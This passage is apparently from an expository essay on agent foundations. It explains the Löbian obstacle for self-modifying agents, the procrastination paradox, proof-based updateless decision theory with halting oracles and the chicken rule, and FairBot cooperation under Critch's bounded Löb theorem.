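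Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements it can't prove, and adds that people can't do much without a proof either. This isn't quite right for q, because anyone who believes that T is sound can see that q is safe. However, the designer could have given the machine the same belief as an axiom. Schmidhuber also thinks that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because it concerns infinite classes of functions and a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to rewrite it.

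Whether a halting oracle would help depends on what the agent asks. If it asks only whether a proof exists, it gets the answer sooner but accepts the same changes as before. If it asks whether q will ever delete the archive, it learns that q is safe even though T cannot prove it.

### Reasoning about a successor without predicting it

Few designers would want to build q. They are more likely to want a successor that reasons better than the present agent, but such a successor is hard to evaluate because the agent can't foresee what it will do. If the agent could predict its successor's every action, it would already be as capable as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, announces a paper on this problem, which it calls Vingean reflection after the science fiction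 writer Vernor Vinge.

A programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without knowing which moves it will make. The proof relies on a fact about the code, such as that the program checks each move against the rules before playing it. An unbounded agent could instead simulate an ordinary successor for any number of steps, but a model that relied on this would assume away the problem of trusting a successor without simulating it.

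Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later Alignment Forum post, defines a set of properties as tiling if no self-modification will change them when the agent and its successor both have them. The post connects this with the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

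### An agent that relies on its successor's proofs

In a simple version of the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study, agent A has a sound theory T, which includes a full description of its environment. Its goal G is that the archive stays intact forever. A acts once, but that action may be to build another agent that acts next. A performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T of "if I do b, then G". If it finds no such proof, it shuts down, which T proves to be harmless.

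Suppose A considers building B, which has the same theory, goal and rule. A doesn't know what B will do, so it tries to show that B is safe whatever it does. To build B, it needs a proof in T of "if I build B, then G". The natural argument has three steps:

1. B acts only on proofs. So for every action b, if B does b, then T proves "if B does b, then G".
2. What T proves is true. So if B does b, then G.
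3. If B does nothing, it shuts down, and G holds in that case too. So building B is safe.

A can prove step 1 in T by inspecting B's code. The code contains a proof checker, and B acts only after the checker accepts a proof. A doesn't need to know which action B will choose or how B will find its proof.

The argument fails at step 2. Let S_b be the sentence "if B does b, then G". A needs T to prove □S_b → S_b for every action b that B might take. We accept each of these implications because we believe T is sound, but A can reason only within T. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trusting a successor in this setting means being able to prove formally that its conclusions will be true.

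A could avoid the problem if B had already found its proof, because A could then check the proof line by line and derive S_b for itself. But A can't give a general guarantee for proofs it hasn't seen, and it needs one if B is to discover anything new.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says that T proves □S → S only if it already proves S. The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for any theory with enough arithmetic:

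- (a) If T ⊢ X, then T ⊢ □X. A proof is a finite object, so T can confirm that it exists.
- (b) T ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Given a proof of X → Y and a proof of X, we can join them to get a proof of Y.
- (c) T ⊢ □X → □□X. This is fact (a) stated inside T.

The proof also uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma, a standard result, shows that for any S there is an L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → S). In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

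Now suppose that T ⊢ □S → S. Then T proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → S), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → S), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the assumption □S → S.
8. L, from line 7, because L is equivalent to □L → S.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
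10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption appears only in line 7, but this is enough to derive S.

In A's case, S is the sentence S_b. So T can justify step 2 for every action only if it already proves S_b for every action, including the action of deleting the archive. If B then looked for a proof that deleting the archive was safe, it would find one and delete the archive. T would have proved something false, but we assumed that T is sound. So A cannot justify building B by this argument even though B is safe, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

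*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) finds the same obstacle in an agent with a less demanding rule. The agent has a default action for every observation, and an untrusted program suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected score is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to trust the successor's proofs. If the successor uses the same theory, Löb's theorem allows this only when the theory already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

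### The obstacle in the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem covers all later changes, because the expected reward from switching includes the effects of whatever the new code does next. This is correct once the machine has a proof, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine will often be unable to prove the theorem. If the new code is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the current machine must show that the new machine's proofs can be trusted, which is step 2 again.

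They also describe a difficulty with the other half of the comparison, the expected reward from keeping p. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. The machine therefore can't rule out that, if it keeps p, it will come across an invalid argument for the best possible code and adopt that code. So it can't show that any change is strictly better than waiting.

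This argument doesn't cover every case. Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. Replacement code that only presses the lever doesn't use proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust any. Waiting also loses rewards that even the best possible code couldn't recover later. The target theorem can therefore have a short proof. The obstacle matters when a successor is valuable because of its reasoning.

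### The procrastination paradox

The obvious remedy, adding step 2 to T as an axiom about the enlarged theory's own proofs, makes that theory inconsistent. A theory can contain "if S is provable in this theory, then S" for every sentence S, but by Löb's theorem it then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show how such an agent would go wrong. The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. It waits if it can prove that the button will still get pressed, and otherwise presses it.

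The agent reasons that if it waits, the next agent will either press the button or wait. The next agent will wait only if it has a proof that someone will press the button later, and by the new axiom, whatever that agent proves is true. The first agent concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it can wait. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013.

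The paradox arises for any agent that trusts its successors' reasoning enough to accept their reasons for waiting as good ones, regardless of the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that it also affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

An agent with a sound theory presses the button, because if the theory proved that waiting was fine, every agent in the series would wait and the theorem would be false. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as how ordinary set theory avoids the paradox. They argue that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

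This requirement counts against another simple remedy, a special rule that lets the agent always build an exact copy of itself. If T is sound, the rule doesn't endanger the archive, because no copy can delete it without a proof that doing so is safe, and there is no such proof. But an agent that wants the button pressed could use the rule to hand the task to a copy at every step. The rule also doesn't cover successors with a different design, such as one that runs on many computers, and Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to want such successors.

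### Using a weaker theory for each successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a way round the obstacle in which each successor uses a weaker theory than the agent that built it. The theories are built up from a trusted theory T0. T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves S, then S" for every sentence S, T2 is T1 plus the same axioms about T1, and so on. If T0 is sound, so are all the others.

An agent that uses T1 can build a successor that uses T0, because step 2 is now an axiom. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since the axiom concerns proofs in T0 and the agent reasons in T1. Similarly, an agent that starts with T7 can build a successor with T6, which can build one with T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and can't justify another successor by this method.

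A designer could avoid running out of levels in practice by starting at level 10^100. A billion levels would be too few if each decision to stay the same also counts as building a copy, as it does for Fallenstein and Soares, because an agent that makes a thousand decisions a second would use them up in less than twelve days. Even starting at 10^100, each successor would need weaker axioms than the agent that built it, so the agent could never use this argument to approve an exact copy. Fallenstein and Soares find the method unsatisfying, though they think it may lead to better ones.

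They consider a result by Fallenstein more promising. It gives an endless sequence of sound theories, so an agent can keep rewriting itself without reaching a last theory. At each step the agent can trust the next theory's proofs, but only for statements of the form "for every number n, a certain check succeeds", where a program can carry out each check. "The archive is intact at step n, for every n" has this form if a program can simulate the environment, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not, so the agent cannot in general leave pressing the button to its successor.

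Many comparisons of expected reward can also be put in this form. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, with the first step weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Everything after the tenth step then adds up to at most 1/1,024. A plan is at least as good as the default if and only if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, the plan's reward over the first m steps plus the most it could still earn afterwards is at least the default's reward over the first n steps. Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation, provided that the rewards and their weights are rational numbers that a program can compute.

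### Using one theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a parametric construction, in which every successor uses the same theory. The theory, K, contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement φ(κ), K has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So K vouches for its own proofs, but only for the next lower value of κ.

We can show by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. Suppose they are all true when κ is 4. Then everything K proves is true when κ is 4, so if K proves φ(κ), then φ(4) is true. This is the condition the axioms impose when κ is 5. The same argument works from any number to the next.

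Löb's theorem causes no trouble, because K can't prove that κ is greater than 0. K therefore proves "if S is provable in K, then S" without that condition only when it can already prove S.

To use K, we divide the goal into stages. Each agent's goal is that the archive stays intact for κ steps after the agent acts. A acts now, and B will act one step later. If κ is 0, A has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, B will act only if K proves that the archive will stay intact for κ steps after B's action. By the axiom, the archive will then stay intact for κ − 1 steps after B's action. Adding the step between the two actions gives the κ steps that A had to prove. B can use the same argument for its own successor, and the series can continue forever.

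We can conclude from outside that the archive will always be safe, because the axioms are true for every value of κ. The agents prove only that it will be safe for κ steps, without knowing what κ is. They also trust a successor's conclusions slightly less than their own, even when the successor is an exact copy. The agent with the button must consider the case where κ is 0, in which it has no reason to trust the next agent. It therefore can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The construction avoids both the obstacle and the paradox, but only some goals can be divided into stages like this.

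### Why an oracle does not solve the problem

All these methods change what the agent can prove without giving it more computing power. The proof of Löb's theorem makes no assumption about how long it takes to find a proof. If T has no proof of "if I build B, then G", a halting oracle would let A find that out immediately.

A could instead ask the oracle whether anything will ever delete the archive if A launches B. A then doesn't have to trust B's proofs, but it can rely on this method only if B gives up the oracle, as with the gate that uses an oracle. B then can't judge its own successors this way. A series of agents with weaker and weaker oracles would run out of levels, like the series from T7 to T0.

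Adding the oracle's answers to the theory wouldn't help either. If A had the correct answer to every halting question as an additional axiom, facts (a), (b) and (c) and Löb's theorem would still hold for provability in the enlarged theory. A could prove much more about ordinary programs but still couldn't justify trusting a successor with the same axioms.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't think an algorithm for general intelligence should require a halting oracle, and they advise choosing a self-improving agent's successors from among programs that one can understand. Similarly, engineers designing a circuit that adds numbers start with a design whose parts they can check, rather than wiring transistors together at random and then trying to determine whether the result can add. An agent can likewise ignore programs like q and consider successors whose code makes step 1 easy to prove. This avoids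 the undecidability of arbitrary programs, but the Löbian obstacle remains, because A still can't complete step 2 even though B is easy to understand.

### The idealisations that remain

Agents that rely on proof are still idealised in other ways. The simple version of A has no deadline, so it can search for a proof indefinitely. With a time limit, it would miss safe actions whose proofs take too long to find. Limiting the length of proofs also changes what the agent can prove, because for any fixed length, T can prove that its own proofs up to that length are correct.

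The agent also treats its axioms as certain. If they describe its hardware incorrectly, it could prove that a harmful action is safe and would have no reason to doubt the proof. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability. Fallenstein and Soares agree that using formal logic to reason about the physical world is unrealistic. They defend it as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and because they expect similar problems to arise in systems that don't use proofs.

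Finally, A has a complete description of its environment, which not all of these models require. Schmidhuber's axioms may describe a range of possible environments, and the agent that Fallenstein and Soares study compares expected scores. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their own model to deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part, and give what they call a very crude extension to probabilities. They leave open what decision rule a self-modifying agent with probabilistic beliefs should use.

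## Why do models of agents that read their own code use a halting oracle?

The agent in the previous section needed one proof that an action was safe, and it could search for that proof by ordinary computation. An agent choosing the best of several actions has to compare them, so it must also reason about actions it will not take. If it does this by proving statements about its own code, a valid proof can lead it to a bad choice. The best-known remedy works only if the agent can determine that certain proofs do not exist, and the halting oracle lets it do this.

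### An agent inside a world program

A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what it means to say that something "would happen" if the agent took another. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, considers what would follow if its algorithm had a certain output. An exact copy of the algorithm would have the same output, and an accurate prediction would match it. A UDT agent actually chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, but in the examples below the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action.

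In the proof-based version of UDT, the world is a program U that returns the agent's score, and the agent is a subprogram A that U calls. A has the source code of both. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills two boxes before the agent chooses between them. As a program, U does the following:

1. Put 1,000 in box 1.
2. Run A. If it outputs 1, put 1,000,000 in box 2, and otherwise leave box 2 empty.
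3. Run A again. If it outputs 1, return the contents of box 2. If it outputs 2, return the contents of both boxes.

The first run of A is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. Since A is deterministic, both runs give the same output, so taking only box 2 earns 1,000,000 and taking both boxes earns 1,000. An agent that treated the prediction as fixed would take both, because that adds 1,000 whatever box 2 contains.

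A evaluates an action by searching for proofs, in a formal theory T such as Peano arithmetic, of sentences like "if A outputs 1, then U returns 1,000,000". A could instead replace every call to A in U with the action and run the result, but this works only if A can locate every call, and the predictor might use a rewritten copy of A that is hard to recognise. Proofs can show that such a copy always gives the same output as A.

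### How a valid proof can lead to a bad choice

In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. For example, "if 7 is even, then 7 is divisible by 10" is true. So if T proves that A will not take some action, it also proves both "if A takes this action, it earns 0" and "if A takes this action, it earns a million". Such proofs, which researchers call spurious, are valid but give no information about what the action is worth.

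*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how a spurious proof can determine what an agent does. Suppose A can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note, and U returns the amount. For each note, A goes through the possible scores in a fixed order, asks a halting oracle whether T proves that taking the note leads to that score, and records the first score for which the answer is yes. A then takes the note with the higher recorded score. The search starts at 0 for the 10-dollar note and at 5 for the 5-dollar note.

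Let F be the sentence "A takes the 5". If T is sound and correctly describes A, U and the oracle, we can carry out this argument in T:

1. Suppose T proves F.
2. Then T proves that A does not take the 10.
3. So T proves "if A takes the 10, then U returns 0".
4. A asks about 0 first for the 10, so it records 0 for the 10.
5. T proves "if A takes the 5, then U returns 5" from the code of U, so A records 5 for the 5.
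6. Therefore A takes the 5.

This shows that T proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, T proves F, and since T is sound, A takes the 5. The statement "if A takes the 10, then U returns 0" is true because A never takes the 10.

So an oracle alone does not prevent spurious proofs. In this example it helps to produce one, because step 4 uses the oracle to infer "A finds it" from "a proof exists". For an agent without an oracle, T could make that inference only if it could also prove a good deal about the agent's search order.

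*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows that the same thing can happen to an ordinary program. Its agent receives a proof from a separate search program and follows the proof's recommendation if the proof is valid. The world returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Let X be the sentence "action 1 returns 5, and any other action returns at most 5", and let the search program look for a proof of X. If a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. X is then true, since its second half concerns actions the agent doesn't take. T can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent gets 5.

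Slepnev built this search program to mislead the agent, but he warns that a harmless-looking design could have the same effect. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before returning 10. A genuine proof that the other action is better must include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof can be short because it doesn't need them. A search program that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first.

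### The chicken rule

Slepnev had published a remedy the year before, based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent does the following:

1. For each action a, ask the oracle whether T proves that A does not take a. If it does, take a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a score u such that T proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". If there is no such score for some action, give up.
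3. Take the action with the highest score found in step 2.

Slepnev describes step 1 as playing chicken with the universe, and it is now known as the chicken rule. It tells the agent to take any action that T proves it will not take. If T is sound, the agent never has to act on this rule. If T proved that A avoids some action, A would take that action, and T would have proved something false.

In Newcomb's problem, T can prove from the code of U alone that taking only box 2 returns 1,000,000 and that taking both returns 1,000. It cannot prove any other score for either action. If T proved that taking only box 2 returns 42, for example, it could also prove that A does not take only box 2, because U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000. We have just seen that a sound T never proves this. So the agent finds only the scores 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2, and takes only box 2 in step 3.

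The rule also blocks the argument about the 5 and the 10. Suppose A checks the 10 first in step 1. If T proved that A takes the 5, it would also prove that A does not take the 10, and A would then take the 10. T can therefore no longer prove that F follows from "F is provable", which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

This protection depends on T being sound as well as consistent, a distinction raised in the discussion of Slepnev's post. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This theory is consistent but unsound. T proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every statement, including "A does not take the 10". So T proves that A will take the 10 in step 1, and therefore that A will not take the 5. In fact, T has no proof that A avoids the 10, so the oracle returns no to the first question. T does prove that A will not take the 5, so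 the oracle returns yes to the second question and A takes the 5.

The method extends to some other problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, but Slepnev had no good solution for players with different programs. The agent also gives up if it can't prove a score for every action.

### What the oracle contributes

Without the oracle, A would have to carry out step 1 by searching for a proof that it avoids some action. If T is sound, no such proof exists, so the search would never end and A would never reach step 2. With the oracle, A can determine that there is no proof. A usually doesn't need the oracle in step 2, because an ordinary search finds a proof whenever one exists.

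A itself calls the oracle, and a halting oracle for ordinary programs can't in general answer questions about programs that call it. But as Slepnev explains, A uses the oracle only to check whether a search through the proofs of T would ever stop. That search is an ordinary program, even though the sentence it looks for is about A. T needs some assumptions about the oracle to prove anything about A. For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev thinks it is enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

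No ordinary program can follow the chicken rule for proofs of every length. Suppose an ordinary program A halts and outputs 1. The record of its run gives a proof in T that A outputs 1, and therefore that A does not output 2. By the chicken rule, A should have output 2. With an oracle, A can halt even though T cannot prove what it outputs, because T cannot prove all of the oracle's answers.

The agent needs step 1 even though the answers there are always no when T is sound. Without that step, the agent is again open to the argument about the 5 and the 10, because its protection comes from what it would do if an answer were yes.

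T can't replace the oracle either. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if T proved "T does not prove that A avoids the 10", it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound theory like T cannot do this.

### Coin flips instead of an oracle

Randomness looks like a less demanding way to stop T from proving what the agent will do. If A takes every action with at least some small probability, T can't rule any of them out, and A can compare the average score for each action.

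Slepnev objects that this works as intended only if all copies of the agent flip the same coins. Suppose A normally takes both boxes but takes only box 2 once in 10,000 times, and the predictor's copy of A flips its own coins. When A takes only box 2, the copy has usually taken both, so box 2 is full only once in 10,000 times and A earns 100 on average. Taking both boxes earns 1,100 on average, so A would go on taking both. If the copies shared their coins, taking only box 2 would always earn 1,000,000.

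Rare actions can also be evidence of something irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes this action, it has probably malfunctioned, so it might pay a large sum to have itself reset. The comparison therefore reflects the action's usual cause as well as its effects.

### Starting with the best outcome

Benson-Tilsen asked which search orders protect an agent that has an oracle but no separate chicken rule. Suppose T proves a wrong score for some action. T also proves the correct score from the code of U, so T proves that A does not take the action, and from that it proves every score for the action. A then records whichever score it asks about first. A's choice therefore depends only on the true scores and on the first score it asks about for each action.

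So only one kind of search order guarantees the best result whatever the true scores are, namely one in which the agent first asks, for every action, about a score at least as high as any it could really get. If T proved that A avoids some action, A would record this very high score for it, which would push A towards taking that action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen finds the strategy unattractive because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that can rewrite its code would keep the rule.

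The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the available actions. It picks the first action that Peano arithmetic proves leads to the outcome being considered, or a default action if there are no such proofs.

Suppose an agent A uses this procedure on itself and acts on a proof of "if A takes a, then U returns u". A then takes a, so if the theory is sound, U does return u. A has already checked every higher score and found no proof, so it gets the best score that the theory can prove for any action. But A still needs the oracle to know that the search for one score has failed before it moves on to the next.

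The guarantee disappears when the procedure evaluates a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the outcomes for "high", "medium" and "low" are 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "medium", the outcome is 3. The procedure may then name "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that logical implication may be the wrong way to express what would have happened.

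### Agents as formulas

Benja Fallenstein, Slepnev and others later recast these agents in provability logic, which studies formulas built from letters, ordinary connectives such as "not" and "if", and the symbol □ for "T proves". In the simplest case, the letter a stands for "A takes action 1" and u for "U returns the high score". If A takes action 1 exactly when T proves that this leads to the high score, and takes action 2 otherwise, we can describe it by

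a ↔ □(a → u).

Another formula describes the world. If action 1 earns the high score, that formula is u ↔ a, and substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since T proves "if a, then a", A takes action 1.

If action 2 earns the high score instead, then u ↔ ¬a, where ¬ means "not". "If a, then not a" is equivalent to "not a", so we get a ↔ □¬a. The solution is that A takes action 1 exactly when T is inconsistent. T is sound, so A takes action 2 and gets the high score, though T can't prove this.

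A standard theorem guarantees a solution whenever a occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side, and an ordinary program can find that solution. We can therefore calculate, without an oracle, what an agent with an oracle would do in worlds that this language can describe. If the agent searches from the best outcome down, this version also doesn't need an explicit chicken rule.

However, the agent in the formula still acts on the fact that a proof does not exist, so we would need an oracle to run it as written. An ordinary program that calculated the solution and then acted on it would be a different agent, and T could prove what it does. The calculation also works only for worlds in this simple language. For example, if the score depended on whether the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture ever halts, provability logic would not be enough to calculate the solution.

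An oracle for what a theory T proves can't tell an agent about facts that T doesn't prove. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent choosing between two actions. Action 2 earns 5, while action 1 earns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that this earns 10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 is intuitively the better choice, but the agent takes action 2 because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that action 1 earns 10. An argument using Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic even proves that if the agent takes action 1, it earns 0.

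If the agent's theory also includes the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent can prove that action 1 earns 10, so it takes that action. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, an agent with a strong enough axiom of this type gets the best available outcome in every problem that can be written in the language of provability logic and where the score provably depends only on which action the agent takes. The result does not cover every world in which the score depends on what someone can prove about the agent.

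### Is the oracle a form of cheating?

The chicken rule requires giving the agent an oracle whose answers the formal theory T can't decide, even though some readers think this is cheating. Otherwise, T could prove what the agent does.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run their procedure, but they offer it as a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. Slepnev similarly says that the aim at this stage is to define what optimisation means. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure as a definition, but it guarantees nothing about an ordinary program that only approximates it.

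Some of the results also hold without an oracle. An agent that considers only proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program, and arguments about it can use versions of Löb's theorem for short proofs instead of the original. Slepnev's earlier model had such a limit, which he disliked because it was an arbitrary number that the world program didn't determine.

### When more computing power earns less

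Even if an agent could have an oracle, the extra power might not raise its score. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The person knows that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the better predictor earns less.

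Newcomb's problem has a similar variant, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (LaVictoire, 2015) compares it with a case in which the agent has less power than the predictor. Both cases use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor fills box 2 only if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

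When the agent has less power than the predictor, it considers only ZFC proofs up to some large fixed length, while the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent always finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it does from a record of the run. ZFC can prove that such a proof exists, and that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove that if it takes only box 2, the predictor will have filled that box and it will earn 1,000,000. It finds no proof that an action earns 1,001,000, because it would then take that action and the proof would be wrong. So it takes only box 2.

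If the two methods are swapped, the predictor has the length limit and the agent can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The predictor always finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove whether it fills box 2. If box 2 is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes earns 1,001,000, and takes both. If box 2 is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both earns 1,000, so it still takes both. The predictor finds a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves box 2 empty. The agent has more computing power than before, but weaker axioms, and earns 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

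It is debatable whether the agent has made a mistake. One commenter on LaVictoire's post notes that Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable, and taking both boxes is arguably right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking only box 2 earns nothing, but not that it earns a million.

The comparison so far has been between a limited search and an unlimited one. A follow-up post, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives both parties oracles. One party uses a halting oracle to find out what ZFC proves. The other works with a theory I will call P, which is Peano arithmetic plus every true sentence of the form "for every number n, a certain check succeeds". The added axioms answer every halting question about ordinary programs,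 so finding out what P proves takes a level-2 oracle.

ZFC proves that P is sound and that P settles what the party with the halting oracle does. Whether that party takes a given action depends only on which of a few sentences of that form are true. P settles each of these sentences, because every true one is an axiom of P and a single counterexample refutes any false one.

The outcomes are the same as before. When the predictor has the level-2 oracle, the agent uses ZFC to prove that the prediction will be correct, takes only box 2 and gets 1,000,000. When the agent has the level-2 oracle, it takes both boxes, the predictor proves in ZFC that it will, and box 2 is empty. In both cases, each party can answer every halting question about ordinary programs, so the agent loses the million because its oracle is stronger than the predictor's.

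## Which results survive when proofs must be short?

The agents in the previous section needed an oracle because an ordinary program cannot search all the proofs of a theory and then report that it found nothing. A program that considers only proofs of up to k symbols needs no oracle, because its search is finite. But theorems about unlimited proof search may fail for it, since a proof can exist and be longer than k symbols. Researchers have studied the effect of such a limit most closely for programs that use proofs to decide whether to cooperate.

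### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, renaming a single variable ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

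It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. They might both find proofs and cooperate, or both find nothing and defect. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". If Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", it also proves B, so the first FairBot has its proof and cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason. We can carry out this argument in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves

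□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. The argument depends only on how each program responds to proofs, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot needs an oracle only to defect. Two FairBots that search by ordinary computation will both find a proof of cooperation and stop, but against a program that always defects, no such proof exists and the search never ends. Some recent work, including *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), still uses the version with unlimited proof search.

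### Why a length limit could prevent cooperation

FairBot(k) is a program that tries every string of up to k symbols. It cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do when playing each other. About 95% predicted that the searches would fail and both would defect. They usually reasoned that FairBot(k) would have to prove that FairBot(k) proves that FairBot(k) proves, and so on, which would never fit into k symbols.

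Löb's theorem doesn't immediately refute this prediction, because its proof keeps replacing short proofs with longer ones. For example, it turns a proof of X into a proof that X is provable. If the proof of X has k symbols, the new proof may have more than k, and FairBot(k) would then not find it.

The fact that FairBot(k) always halts also doesn't guarantee a short proof of what it does. The record of its run is a proof, but if the program has tried every string of up to k symbols, that record is far longer than k symbols.

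### The parametric bounded Löb's theorem

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof lengths, and published it in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Write □[n] S for "S has a proof in T of at most n symbols". The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a whole number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". It has two hypotheses about p:

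- There is a number k1 such that T proves, for all k > k1 at once, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k).
- The function f is computable and increasing, and f(k) eventually stays above a certain multiple of log k.

The conclusion is that, for some number k2, T proves p(k) for all k > k2.

The theorem also makes four assumptions about T:

- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
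- Proofs in T can introduce abbreviations and expand them.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, T can prove that it does, in a proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of n.

Critch's general version allows other proof lengths in the last assumption. If confirming a proof of n symbols in T takes e(n) symbols, then f(k) must grow faster than e applied to a multiple of log k.

For two FairBots, f(k) = k. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy, the program finds it and cooperates. T can prove from the program's code that this holds for every k, so both hypotheses hold. Two copies of FairBot(k) therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough.

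### What each step of the proof costs

The argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but adds a second, much smaller limit g(k) on the length of proofs of the self-referential sentence. This limit must grow faster than log k, but slowly enough that confirming a proof of g(k) symbols takes fewer than f(k) symbols. When f(k) is k, g(k) can be the square of log k.

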